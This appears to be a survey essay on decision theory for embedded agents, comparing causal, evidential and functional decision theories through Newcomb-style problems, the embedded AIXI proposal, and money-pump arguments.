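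A defender of CDT will object that the second model has the causal order wrong, because it lets chance fill the box after the choice, when the box was filled before it. This is a good answer in Newcomb's problem, where the story states the order of events. But it means that CDT's advice depends on causal facts that the statistics of acts and percepts do not determine. David Lewis built this requirement into the theory by making the states "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies completely how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. Later versions by Howard Sobel and by Joyce give the same answer however one divides up the states, which removes the trouble with the two Newcomb tables, but they still need causal probabilities as input.

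For an embedded agent, that input may be hard to find. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a machine that can overheat, where some choices take more computation than others. A causal graph that treats the choice as a single node leaves out the transistors and therefore the heat produced by reaching the choice, while a graph that includes the transistors has no single node for the choice. Everitt and colleagues say that a general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state is still an open question.

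EDT avoids this choice, but its answer depends similarly on the agent's credences about its own acts. The idle move in the doctor problem shows how much these credences can matter, and an agent about to decide has little to base them on. In both theories, then, the answer depends partly on a feature of the model that coherence does not determine.

Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by whether they "win", meaning get the most utility. Since CDT loses with the boxes and EDT with the kitten, they conclude that neither is the final answer. They also object, regardless of which theory wins, that none of the three agents models itself running the procedure that produces its actions, although all three have beliefs about those actions. None can therefore represent the logical link between an agent and its copy in a prisoner's dilemma. Timeless and updateless decision theory were attempts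 to represent this link, but neither had an exact formulation, and Everitt and colleagues left the decision theory of embedded agents as an open problem.

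## Does placing the agent inside its world favour evidential reasoning?

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) makes the strongest recent case that an ideal embedded agent would reason evidentially. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, mostly Google researchers but also including Hutter, rebuild AIXI as an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. They argue that such an agent should treat its actions as evidence about similar agents, and that it can cooperate with them where a causal agent could not.

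### Universes instead of environments

AIXI's hypotheses are environments, which take the agent's actions as input and do not predict them. Meulemans and colleagues use universes instead. A universe λ assigns probabilities to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so it has two parts:

- λ(a | h), the probability that the agent does *a* after history *h*.
- λ(e | h, a), the probability that percept *e* follows.

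The first part describes the agent and the second describes everything else, including any other agents. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues' model, the hidden state is now the universe.

The agent does not know which universe it lives in. It gives each possible universe λ a prior weight w(λ) and uses the weights to average the universes into a mixture, ρ. On every turn it updates the weights by Bayes' rule twice, first on its own action and then on the percept, whereas AIXI updates only on the percept.

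A small example, adapted from theirs, shows what the extra update does. There are two universes with equal weight. In the first, the agent does *a* with probability 0.9, and percept *e* follows with probability 0.9. In the second, both probabilities are 0.1. The action does not affect the percept in either universe. But if the agent does *a*, updating on that action raises the weight of the first universe from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of *e* becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Without this update, the probability of *e* is 0.5.

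To find its "embedded best response", the agent replaces the forecasts of its own actions in the mixture ρ with a candidate policy and keeps the conditional forecasts ρ(e | h, a). It then calculates the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The best response is the policy with the highest total. In the example, this calculation uses 0.82 as the probability of *e* given *a*, where a causal agent would use 0.5, so the rule is action-evidential theory applied to universes.

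### Why simple worlds contain similar agents

An agent's act is evidence about its environment only if the prior links the two. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link in a universe with policy π and environment ν by its "degree of functional similarity",

log [ w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ].

This quantity is zero if the prior treats the policy and the environment as independent, and positive if the prior makes them more probable together than they would be if independent. Its average over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, which measures how much learning about one would reveal about the other.

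Like AIXI, the embedded agent gives a hypothesis less weight the longer its shortest program is. Under this simplicity prior, functional similarity is roughly the description length of the policy plus that of the environment, minus that of the whole universe. Suppose a policy takes 500 bits to describe, and the environment consists of a second agent with the same policy plus 50 bits of rules for a game. Described separately, the policy and the environment take 500 + 550 = 1,050 bits. A program for the whole universe can store the policy once and run it twice, so it needs only about 550 bits. The functional similarity is then about 1,050 − 550 = 500 bits.

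Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior always links policy and environment in this way, whichever programming language one uses to measure length, and that pairs can be arbitrarily similar. They expect real agents to resemble each other too, since many AI systems share a base model, related organisms share genes, and unrelated agents often find the same solution to a problem.

The theorem does not show how strong the link is between a particular agent and the opponent it faces. Its proof constructs a special family of policies and environments around a shared subroutine, although a second theorem covers a much wider range of program templates. Some priors with very strong links also have mixtures that make exactly the same predictions as priors with none, so the agent's best response is the same with or without the link.

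### How two copies come to cooperate

In the paper's main example, two identical embedded agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs used earlier (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Each agent cares only about the current round but remembers the earlier ones. Neither knows that it is facing its copy. Each starts with a credence of α that the other player has the same policy, and 1 − α that the other's policy was drawn independently from a prior over policies.

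Suppose an agent currently has credence *c* that it faces a copy, and that an independent player would cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating is worth 2 × [*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*], because a copy will cooperate too. Defecting is worth *c* + (1 − *c*)(2*p* + 1). Cooperating is therefore worth 2*c* − 1 more than defecting, so the agent cooperates once it thinks it is more likely than not to be facing a copy.

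The agents learn about each other from their moves. If *m* is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have made the moves seen so far, then

c = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

At the start, *m* is 1 and *c* equals α. Each round of matching moves tends to lower *m* and raise *c*. If α = 0.1 and *m* halves in each early round, *c* is 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four, so the agents defect in the first four rounds and cooperate from the fifth on.

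The two agents may also never cooperate. While both defect, *m* cannot fall below the prior probability of policies that would keep defecting against a defector for ever. If that probability is 0.2, *c* never rises above 0.36, and they defect in every round.

Cooperation therefore depends on the prior as well as the evidential rule. Meulemans and colleagues favour a large α because a universe with two copies of one agent has about half the description length of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. The argument is reasonable, but they choose the prior in this example by hand, and their theorem about simplicity does not give a value for α.

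### The equilibria and the convergence theorem

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, no player can do better by changing only their own policy. Mutual cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium, because a player who defects against a cooperator gets a payoff of 3, which is more than they would get by cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives to Nash equilibrium.

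In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probabilities for what actually happens. This accuracy requirement doesn't restrict what an agent believes would follow from acts it never takes. In the approximate version, the beliefs need only be within some small distance ε of the truth.

In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents have common knowledge instead of private beliefs. They all know the actual policies and share a "dependency distribution", which weights the universes that nature or a designer allows. They use it to work out what would follow from an act that has probability zero. If a designer allows only universes in which both players run the same program, a player considering defection must suppose that the other defects too, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium.

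The convergence theorem concerns infinitely repeated games in which the players see one another's moves. For any ε > 0, with probability greater than 1 − ε, embedded agents that always make their best response will be playing a subjective embedded equilibrium to within ε after some finite time. If they all have the same mixture, their behaviour also comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium.

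The theorem requires a "grain of truth", which an agent has if its prior gives positive weight to the universe it lives in. This is difficult to arrange because that universe contains the agent, whose policy depends on its prior, so adding the policy to the prior can change the policy. AIXI lacks a grain of truth when it interacts with another AIXI, since neither belongs to the class of programs that the other considers. Wyeth (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that he and Hutter looked for a formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent, and found both positive and negative results.

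Meulemans and colleagues use an oracle to provide the grain of truth. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids paradox by answering some questions at random. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. No computer could run the resulting agents, and they must all share the same oracle.

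In a more general setting, where agents cannot see everything and do not know the reward function, the subjective equilibrium rules out very little, because any set of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent may be convinced that any change in its routine would be disastrous, so it never makes one and never learns otherwise. The same result holds for the corresponding equilibrium for dualistic agents.

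### What the theorems prove and what the definition assumes

A causal agent could use the same universes, prior and predictions, but update on its actions only after taking them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the mixture's forecasts approach the true probabilities whatever policy the agent follows, as long as the mixture has a grain of truth. In the two-universe example, a causal agent would use a probability of 0.5 while choosing and 0.82 after acting. Two causal copies could correctly learn to expect mutual defection.

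The paper claims that causal reasoning can make an agent's predictions less accurate. It proves that a linked prior predicts at least as well, on average, as a version that treats policy and environment as independent. But that average is weighted by the linked prior itself, and a causal agent can also have a linked prior.

Convergence does not favour evidential agents either, because each kind of agent converges to the equilibrium that matches its own definition of a best response. As the paper recounts, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that dualistic Bayesian agents with a grain of truth come to play approximate Nash equilibria in repeated games.

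The evidential element therefore comes from that definition. Meulemans and colleagues adopt it because it allows forms of cooperation that are unavailable to causal agents, and because it suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. A causal theorist will not accept the first reason, because she thinks it is a mistake to cooperate with a copy in a one-off dilemma. The second is a good reason for an engineer, but it has little bearing on what an ideal agent would do.

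They also argue, more philosophically, that the do-operator represents an action as a push from outside the system, whereas an embedded agent's deliberation is part of how its universe unfolds. This argument has some force, but the embedded best response also involves a cut, since the agent deletes its forecast of its own action and inserts a policy of its choice. It differs from CDT only in letting the inserted action change the weights of the universes.

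The rule also responds to every correlation, whatever its source. If *a* in the two-universe example means cooperating and *e* means that one's twin cooperates, the evidential calculation looks sensible to many people. The numbers are the same when *a* means leaving the kitten alone and *e* means being free of the parasite, but most people think the evidential agent is then making a mistake. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of functional similarity could pick up correlations that don't come from similar programs. FDT treats the two cases differently because only the twin runs the agent's decision procedure.

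The paper sets FDT and policy-evidential theory aside in a footnote because they are hard to formalise for sequences of decisions and not closely related to current predictive models. It later argues that its agent gets much of what FDT is meant to provide without supposing that a program gives an output it does not give. The agent is uncertain which program it is, so it can update on its own choice. This approach is more precise than FDT as it stands, but that gives no reason to think an ideal agent would reject FDT if someone formalised it.

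Even the cooperation can arise without an evidential rule. In another of the paper's examples, a dualistic agent gives weight α to an environment that copies its moves. If α is above the same threshold as before, the agent comes to cooperate because it wrongly believes that its cooperation *causes* the other player's. AIXI would one-box after long experience for much the same reason. Meulemans and colleagues think a large α is harder to justify here, but a program that repeats its input is very short, so a simplicity prior should give it a fair amount of weight.

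### Acts the agent is certain it will not take

The theorem's other condition is a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the mixture must give every action a positive probability after every history, because EDT cannot evaluate an act of probability zero. Learning makes this problem worse, because as an embedded agent gets better at predicting its own behaviour, the probability it gives to every act that it reliably rejects approaches zero.

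The "five-and-ten" problem shows what can go wrong. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses it in surveying the obstacles to formalising agents that are part of their world. An agent that knows its own source code can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would yield and acts on what it finds. Suppose it proves that if it takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0. It then takes the five. Since it does not take the ten, the second half of the statement is true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false first part counts as true.

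So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the agent can prove this by studying its own code. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. The misleading proof therefore exists, and an agent that finds it before finding a better proof takes the five.

An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it will take the five, it can assign any value to taking the ten without contradicting its other credences, including a value of zero, which would confirm its choice.

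The simplest repair is to keep every probability above zero. Meulemans and colleagues note that including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. But then the value of a rejected act may depend entirely on that universe. Suppose that an agent in a single round of the twin dilemma is almost certain that both players will cooperate, and that it defects only in the random universe. The other player cooperates half the time in that universe, so defecting is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Cooperating is worth very slightly less than 2, because of the small chance that the random universe is the real one, so the agent defects. In the cosmic-ray example from Soares and Fallenstein, the agent likewise judges an act by the odd circumstances in which it would actually perform it.

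An agent can also choose at random now and then, so that it has experience of every act. Each random choice lowers its expected utility, however, and a random defection may not be good evidence about a deliberate one. If two copies randomise independently, for example, one copy's random defection does not indicate that the other has defected. Agents that rely on proofs can also follow a rule that they must take any act they prove they will not take. If its proofs are sound, such an agent can never prove in advance that it will reject an option.

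For their exact equilibria, Meulemans and colleagues consider a series of beliefs in which both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, and they let ε shrink to zero. In the limit, the agent is certain of mutual cooperation but still believes that if it defected, its twin would too, so it values defecting at 1 and cooperating at 2.

In a different series, the agent defects alone with probability ε while its twin cooperates. As ε shrinks, the agent again becomes certain of mutual cooperation, but now defecting is worth 3, so cooperating is no longer a best response. Whether cooperation is an equilibrium therefore depends on the choice of series, and nothing that the agents ever observe can favour one series over the other. In an embedded equilibrium, the dependency distribution specifies the series, and someone has to supply that distribution from outside.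 CDT can evaluate an act of probability zero without such a distribution, but it needs a causal diagram instead.

### A worst-case alternative

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism assumes that the world is too complex for an agent's hypotheses to include a complete and correct description of it. The agent leaves some of its uncertainty without probabilities and ranks each policy by its expected reward under the worst hypothesis it still considers possible. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps the reward it expected from them as a constant in later calculations, so that its later choices agree with its original plan. In this respect it is closer to updateless than to action-evidential theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents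 a first version for simple problems and reports that it finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem, where it outperforms agents that use classical decision theories. In this version, rewards can depend directly on the agent's policy, so a policy of one-boxing comes with a full box. The agent does not need to treat its act as evidence about a prediction, but the modeller must already have represented how the predictor responds to the policy.

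## Can arguments from success or exploitation pick out the right theory?

People who favour one-boxing often appeal to results. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers leave Newcomb's problem with $990,000 on average and two-boxers leave with $11,000. David Lewis, a two-boxer, reported in 1981 that his opponents asked, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The argument appears to need no theory of rationality, since it only compares how much money each group receives.

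### Rich one-boxers and blue eyes

Causal theorists accept the figures but deny that they measure how well people chose. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, points out that a one-boxer who won $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who won $1,000 would have got nothing by taking only one. Schwarz adds that first-class passengers are also richer than other passengers, but buying a first-class ticket isn't what makes them rich.

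Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, makes the same point with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are as before, but an observer puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers get much richer, but only because their eyes are blue. Wells thinks Newcomb's predictor is just as biased. If it works from a brain scan, it rewards people who have a certain neural property, and those people also tend to one-box.

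An evidentialist can agree about Bluecomb and still one-box in Newcomb's problem. In Bluecomb, someone who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the opaque box from her choice, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, her choice is evidence about what the box contains. The two sides disagree about whether that difference matters, so the analogy will mostly persuade people who already lean towards CDT. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* challenges the reply that two-boxers never had the opportunity to win more. It uses Frankfurt cases, a kind of thought experiment from discussions of free will, and argues that anyone who accepts the usual claim about lost opportunities in those cases cannot excuse two-boxers with this reply.

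Restating the argument in terms of expected returns does not help either. As Wells notes, the "expected return" on one-boxing is the average payoff given that the agent one-boxes. This is how EDT measures value, and a causal theorist has no reason to accept it as the standard.

### Cases in which evidential agents end up poorer

Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in 2008 in which the taunt seems to apply to the other side. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and before each game the agent must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win.

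EDT recommends the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or that she will lose, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet costs less. She therefore backs them every time and loses an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 per game, while someone who always backs the Yankees gains an average of $0.70.

Arif Ahmed, the defender of EDT, and Huw Price answered that the comparison mixes people who have heard different things. Among people who hear that they will win, Red Sox backers get $2 and Yankees backers get $1. Among people who hear that they will lose, Red Sox backers lose $1 and Yankees backers lose $2. The evidential agents, who back the Red Sox, do better in both groups.

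Wells agrees that the case fails, and adds that CDT does not consistently recommend betting on the Yankees. If an agent who follows CDT hears that she will lose her bet, and she expects to bet on the Yankees, she must conclude that the Yankees will lose, which makes the Red Sox look like the better bet.

Wells offers a replacement. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and the agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying for it looks absurd. But a reliable predictor has forecast whether she will pay, and has set a light accordingly:

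- If the box holds the cheque and she will take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and she will pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

The agent can look at the light for nothing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking. For a perfect predictor, EDT gives these values after she looks:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
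|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, for example, paying for the box rules out the bill, while taking it for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill. An evidential agent who looks will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees, and she will lose $2,000 on average. Because she can foresee this, she pays the fee instead of looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives everyone the same chance of the cheque, so the evidentialist cannot blame her losses on worse opportunities.

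This case is harder for evidentialists than the baseball bets, because even the evidential agent, before she looks, expects causal agents to do better. She can reply that her only problem is being unable to commit in advance, since under EDT she would choose the plan "look, then take the box for free" if she could be sure of carrying it out. Wells answers that the causal agent cannot commit in advance either, and still does better.

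An evidentialist could also repeat the reply to Arntzenius. Among people who have seen the light on, those who pay for the box do better on average, and the same is true among people who have seen the light off. This defends each purchase, but it is still awkward that an agent spends $2,000 to avoid free information.

### Who faces the same choice?

These disputes depend on which people we compare. We could compare people who have the same information but choose differently. We could also run an experiment in which, after the predictor has prepared the boxes, a coin toss determines whether each person is made to take one box or both. Or we could compare people who had different dispositions before the predictor examined them. The table gives the results for Newcomb's problem and for a version in which both boxes are transparent, again with a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

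| People compared | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Same information, different choices | One-boxers ahead by $979,000 | Two-boxers ahead by $1,000 |
| Made to choose differently after the boxes are full | Two-boxers ahead by $1,000 | Two-boxers ahead by $1,000 |
| Different dispositions before the prediction | One-boxers ahead by $979,000 | One-boxers ahead by $979,000 |

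The top row matches EDT's advice, the middle row matches CDT's, and the bottom row matches FDT's and UDT's. Each theory does best on its own measure, and choosing a measure is probably about as hard as choosing a theory.

Schwarz thinks two people face the same choice only if everything relevant outside their control is the same, including what is in the opaque box. Ahmed thinks they face the same choice if they have the same information. Supporters of FDT treat someone who sees a full box and someone who sees an empty one as in the same situation. Schwarz says he cannot justify his standard without begging the question, and that the others cannot justify theirs.

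Everyone agrees that it would be worth becoming a one-boxer before the prediction is made, which gives the bottom row some claim to be neutral. But that row ranks dispositions, and a causal theorist can grant that a disposition is worth having while denying that the acts it leads to are rational. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* draws a stronger conclusion from the lack of an agreed meaning for "better", comparing arguments about decision theory to arguments about the best programming language.

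### What if a government could choose the theory?

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) tries to fix the measure of success in advance. He imagines a policy-maker who can get a whole population to follow one decision theory, perhaps through education, and wants to know which theory would make people best off on average.

His model is a set of structural equations. Each equation determines a variable from its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects the variable. In the smoking example, separate equations determine whether a person has the lesion, whether she smokes, whether she gets cancer, and what her utility is. The model represents a person as one complete set of values for the error terms. To work out what would happen if she smoked, we replace the equation for smoking with a fixed "yes", which is the do-operator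 in another notation.

Sjölander then adds two variables, the decision theory D that the person follows and her subjective model M of the world. Writing U for utility and U(a) for the utility a person would get if something set her act to *a*, he defines three theories:

- An EDT agent picks the act with the highest E(U | A = a), the average utility among people who do *a*.
- A CDT agent picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average utility if everyone did *a*.
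- An agent who follows "personal decision theory" (PDT), which is Sjölander's own proposal, picks the act with the highest utility she expects for herself.

The policy-maker's measure is E(U(d)), the average utility if everyone's decision theory were set to *d*. The theorems rely on the assumptions that people's subjective models are correct in the respect that their theory uses, and that a decision theory affects people's utility only through the act it leads to. Sjölander mentions that the second assumption could fail even in ordinary life, because following CDT might make people so introspective that they became unhappy.

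Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same advice, such as EDT, and PDT does at least as well as every theory. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% not smoking, and that the better option gives a utility of 1 and the worse one 0. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows PDT, each person does what is better for her and the average is 1.

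The result for PDT is not very surprising, because in this framework an agent with a correct personal model knows exactly what utility each act would give her, and nobody who knows that can do better. Many causal theorists would say that an agent should use everything she knows about herself, in which case PDT is CDT with better information. Sjölander himself suspects that some writers have understood CDT this way.

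The result for CDT also follows almost directly from its premises. If a theory matters only through its acts, and everyone performs the same act, then the measure reduces to E(U(a)), which is what CDT maximises. EDT falls behind because its followers use statistics about how people behave now, when the lesion influences who smokes. If everyone followed EDT, the lesion would no longer influence anyone's choice, as Sjölander's model implies. Smoking would then stop being evidence of the lesion, so an evidentialist who noticed this would smoke.

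Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption. A good predictor may detect signs of how a person reasons, so a person's decision theory can affect the prediction, and through it the money in the box, without going through her act. Sjölander therefore works out this case separately. Let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one, and let Δ be the amount by which following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. CDT does better than EDT only if

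Δ < x/z.

With the usual sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, x/z is 0.001, so the policy-maker should choose EDT if converting people from CDT to EDT lowers their chance of being predicted to two-box by more than a tenth of a percentage point. She should choose CDT if the conversion has no effect on the prediction, because each person then gets an extra $1,000 by two-boxing.

The best rule can involve chance. Suppose a person who two-boxes with probability *p* leads the predictor to expect two-boxing with probability *p*². The best value of *p* is then 0.0005, and following that rule earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

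Sjölander makes the measure explicit, and his results show that in Newcomb's problem the ranking depends on how the predictor works. But a causal theorist doesn't have to accept the policy-maker's question, because the policy-maker acts before the prediction and the person in front of the boxes acts after it.

### Selling boxes to a causal theorist

An agent who ends up with less than someone else may have had worse luck or worse options. Handing over money that the agent could have kept looks more damaging. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who offers two closed boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

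Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 0.25 probability of containing the $3, so the seller expects to make $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. An EDT agent therefore declines the offer.

A CDT agent uses the credences he had before taking his own choice into account. Suppose his credence is *p*₁ that the seller expected him to buy the first box and *p*₂ that she expected him to buy the second. By his lights, the boxes then contain money with probabilities 1 − *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₂. Since *p*₁ and *p*₂ cannot add up to more than 1, at least one of these probabilities is one half or more. Buying that box seems to him to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he updates on his choice and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

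An extra step turns the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. He knows that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of offers that guarantees a loss.

The seller can profit even if she predicts a real causal theorist only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3 and make about five cents per sale on average, while the buyer still expects a profit. People are at least that predictable, even when being predictable loses them money. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. And anyone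 who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

Schwarz gives a better reply in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He holds that a choice should maximise expected utility by the agent's credences when she makes it, and those take account of what she is about to do. A causal agent who settles on the first box then expects it to be empty and prefers the second. If she settles on the second, she expects that one to be empty and prefers the first. So she cannot rationally settle on either and should stay undecided. If the seller can only guess how her indecision will end, she picks a full box half the time and makes $0.50 on average, more than an evidential agent makes by declining.

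This reply depends on the seller being unable to foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. If she can foresee it, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks that declining is then intuitively better than buying, but he also considers the possibility that rationality does not settle what to do. Oesterheld and Conitzer block a similar reply, in which the buyer decides by tossing a coin. In one version of their case, the seller watches the buyer and removes the money if he uses a coin. Tossing a coin would then cause the money to be removed, so it is irrational according to CDT, and he buys a box as before.

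One could also alter CDT. An agent could refuse to form exact credences about the boxes and judge each option by the least favourable probabilities she considers reasonable. She would then decline the boxes and still two-box in Newcomb's problem. Or, on Tuesday, she could follow the plan CDT would have committed her to on Monday. That saves the $0.20 but doesn't help with the original offer, which involves only one decision.

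Planning ahead also makes the advice she receives depend on trivial details. Suppose that on Thursday she decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday the predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. If she follows the plan that looked best at her first decision, she one-boxes, but only because she had a decision to make about a peppermint before the scan.

The scheme therefore seriously harms a causal agent who acts on the credences she had before deliberating. Schwarz's version does better, but it has no answer when the predictor is accurate enough.

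### Buttons, swaps and insurance

Ahmed has his own Dutch book, Psycho Insurance, which Schwarz describes in *A dutch book against CDT?*. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a reliable predictor expected her to press it and earns her $1 otherwise. She may then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. She will take this bet because she trusts the predictor. If she initially thinks the predictor probably expected her to press, CDT seems to recommend pressing. She then loses $0.50 whether the prediction was right or wrong.

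Schwarz again distinguishes the credences at the start from those at the end. Pressing seems stable, because an agent who expects to press will see no reason to change her mind. But not pressing is also stable, and it gains her $0.50. Schwarz favours a form of CDT that picks the best stable option, and an agent who follows it avoids the loss. A more permissive form of CDT may still allow the loss.

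Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* presents a case that resists this treatment. In Schwarz's version, an agent takes one of three boxes arranged in a circle and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A predictor has put $0 in the box she will end up with, $100 in the one after that and −$100 in the remaining one. If she intends to keep her box, the next one contains $100, so swapping looks better. If she intends to swap, her own box contains −$100 and the next one $0, so swapping still looks better. She therefore always swaps and loses $60. An evidential agent keeps her box and breaks even.

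Schwarz admits it seems odd to pay for a swap when the boxes are symmetrical. He answers that the predictor treats causal agents worse, as in Newcomb's problem, by putting −$100 in the box they first pick. Gallow also thinks causal theorists can avoid the problem, by being more careful about when one decision counts as part of a larger one.

Ahmed's other case, Newcomb Insurance, is not mainly about losing money. It tests the dominance argument for two-boxing. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* gives the total payoffs:

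| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The agent trusts the predictor, so she will bet that the prediction was right. Knowing this, a causal agent may take one box or two, depending on what she thinks the prediction was. Whichever she does, making the other choice and betting on "wrong" would have paid $50 more in both columns. Causal theorists reject one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because the agent knows that another act would have paid more. Ahmed asks why they should follow that principle for single acts but ignore it for sequences of acts.

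Schwarz answers that an agent controls only what she does now. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but that doesn't show that either made a mistake, since neither could have brought about mutual cooperation alone. On this view, an agent's later choices are like another player's. The position is consistent, but it means accepting that CDT's advice depends on whether she makes the two choices together or one after the other, even though she has the same desires and no new information at the second stage.

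### A letter about termites

Exploiters can also profit from evidential agents. In 2015, Conitzer published a Dutch book against them based on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person cannot remember whether she has already woken up once. Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares discuss a simpler case, XOR blackmail, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor who knows whether the rumour is true, and who never lies, writes to ask her for $1,000. He explains that he sends the letter only if either the house has termites or she will pay, but not both.

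If she pays, the house must be sound, and if she refuses, it must have termites, so EDT tells her to pay, even though paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. Suppose that 1% of such houses have them. Homeowners who would pay get the letter whenever their house is sound and lose $1,000 each time, or $990 on average. Homeowners who would refuse pay nothing, and their houses have termites just as often. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

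An evidentialist can point out that, among people who hold the letter, those who pay have lost $1,000 and those who refuse have lost $1,000,000. Ahmed and Price gave the same defence in the baseball case. It seems weaker to many people here, because the predictor chose who gets a letter to produce that statistic.

### Does FDT win every fair problem?

Levinstein and Soares use such cases to argue for FDT. An FDT agent takes the million in Newcomb's problem and also refuses to pay the blackmailer. In their paper's title story, a man meets Death in Damascus and can stay there or pay to flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will choose and will wait for him there. Whichever city the man expects to be in, the other looks safer under CDT, so he may waste his last money on the journey. An FDT agent sees that Death's forecast will match his decision, so he stays and keeps his money.

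No theory can do best in every problem, because someone could always set up a problem that punishes people for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem. They count a problem as fair if the agent has no false beliefs and her payoff depends only on what she does, or would have done, in that problem.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) replies that the word "depends" hides the disagreement. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means dependence on what the agent controls, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz grants that on one reading FDT does better in many of these problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

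Schwarz also gives cases in which following FDT seems clearly bad. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1, and you know that nothing like this will ever happen again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant once the blackmailer has written to you. Supporters of FDT answer that someone who would refuse will rarely get such a letter. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents may do better over a lifetime, but doubts that this is a test of whether a choice is rational.

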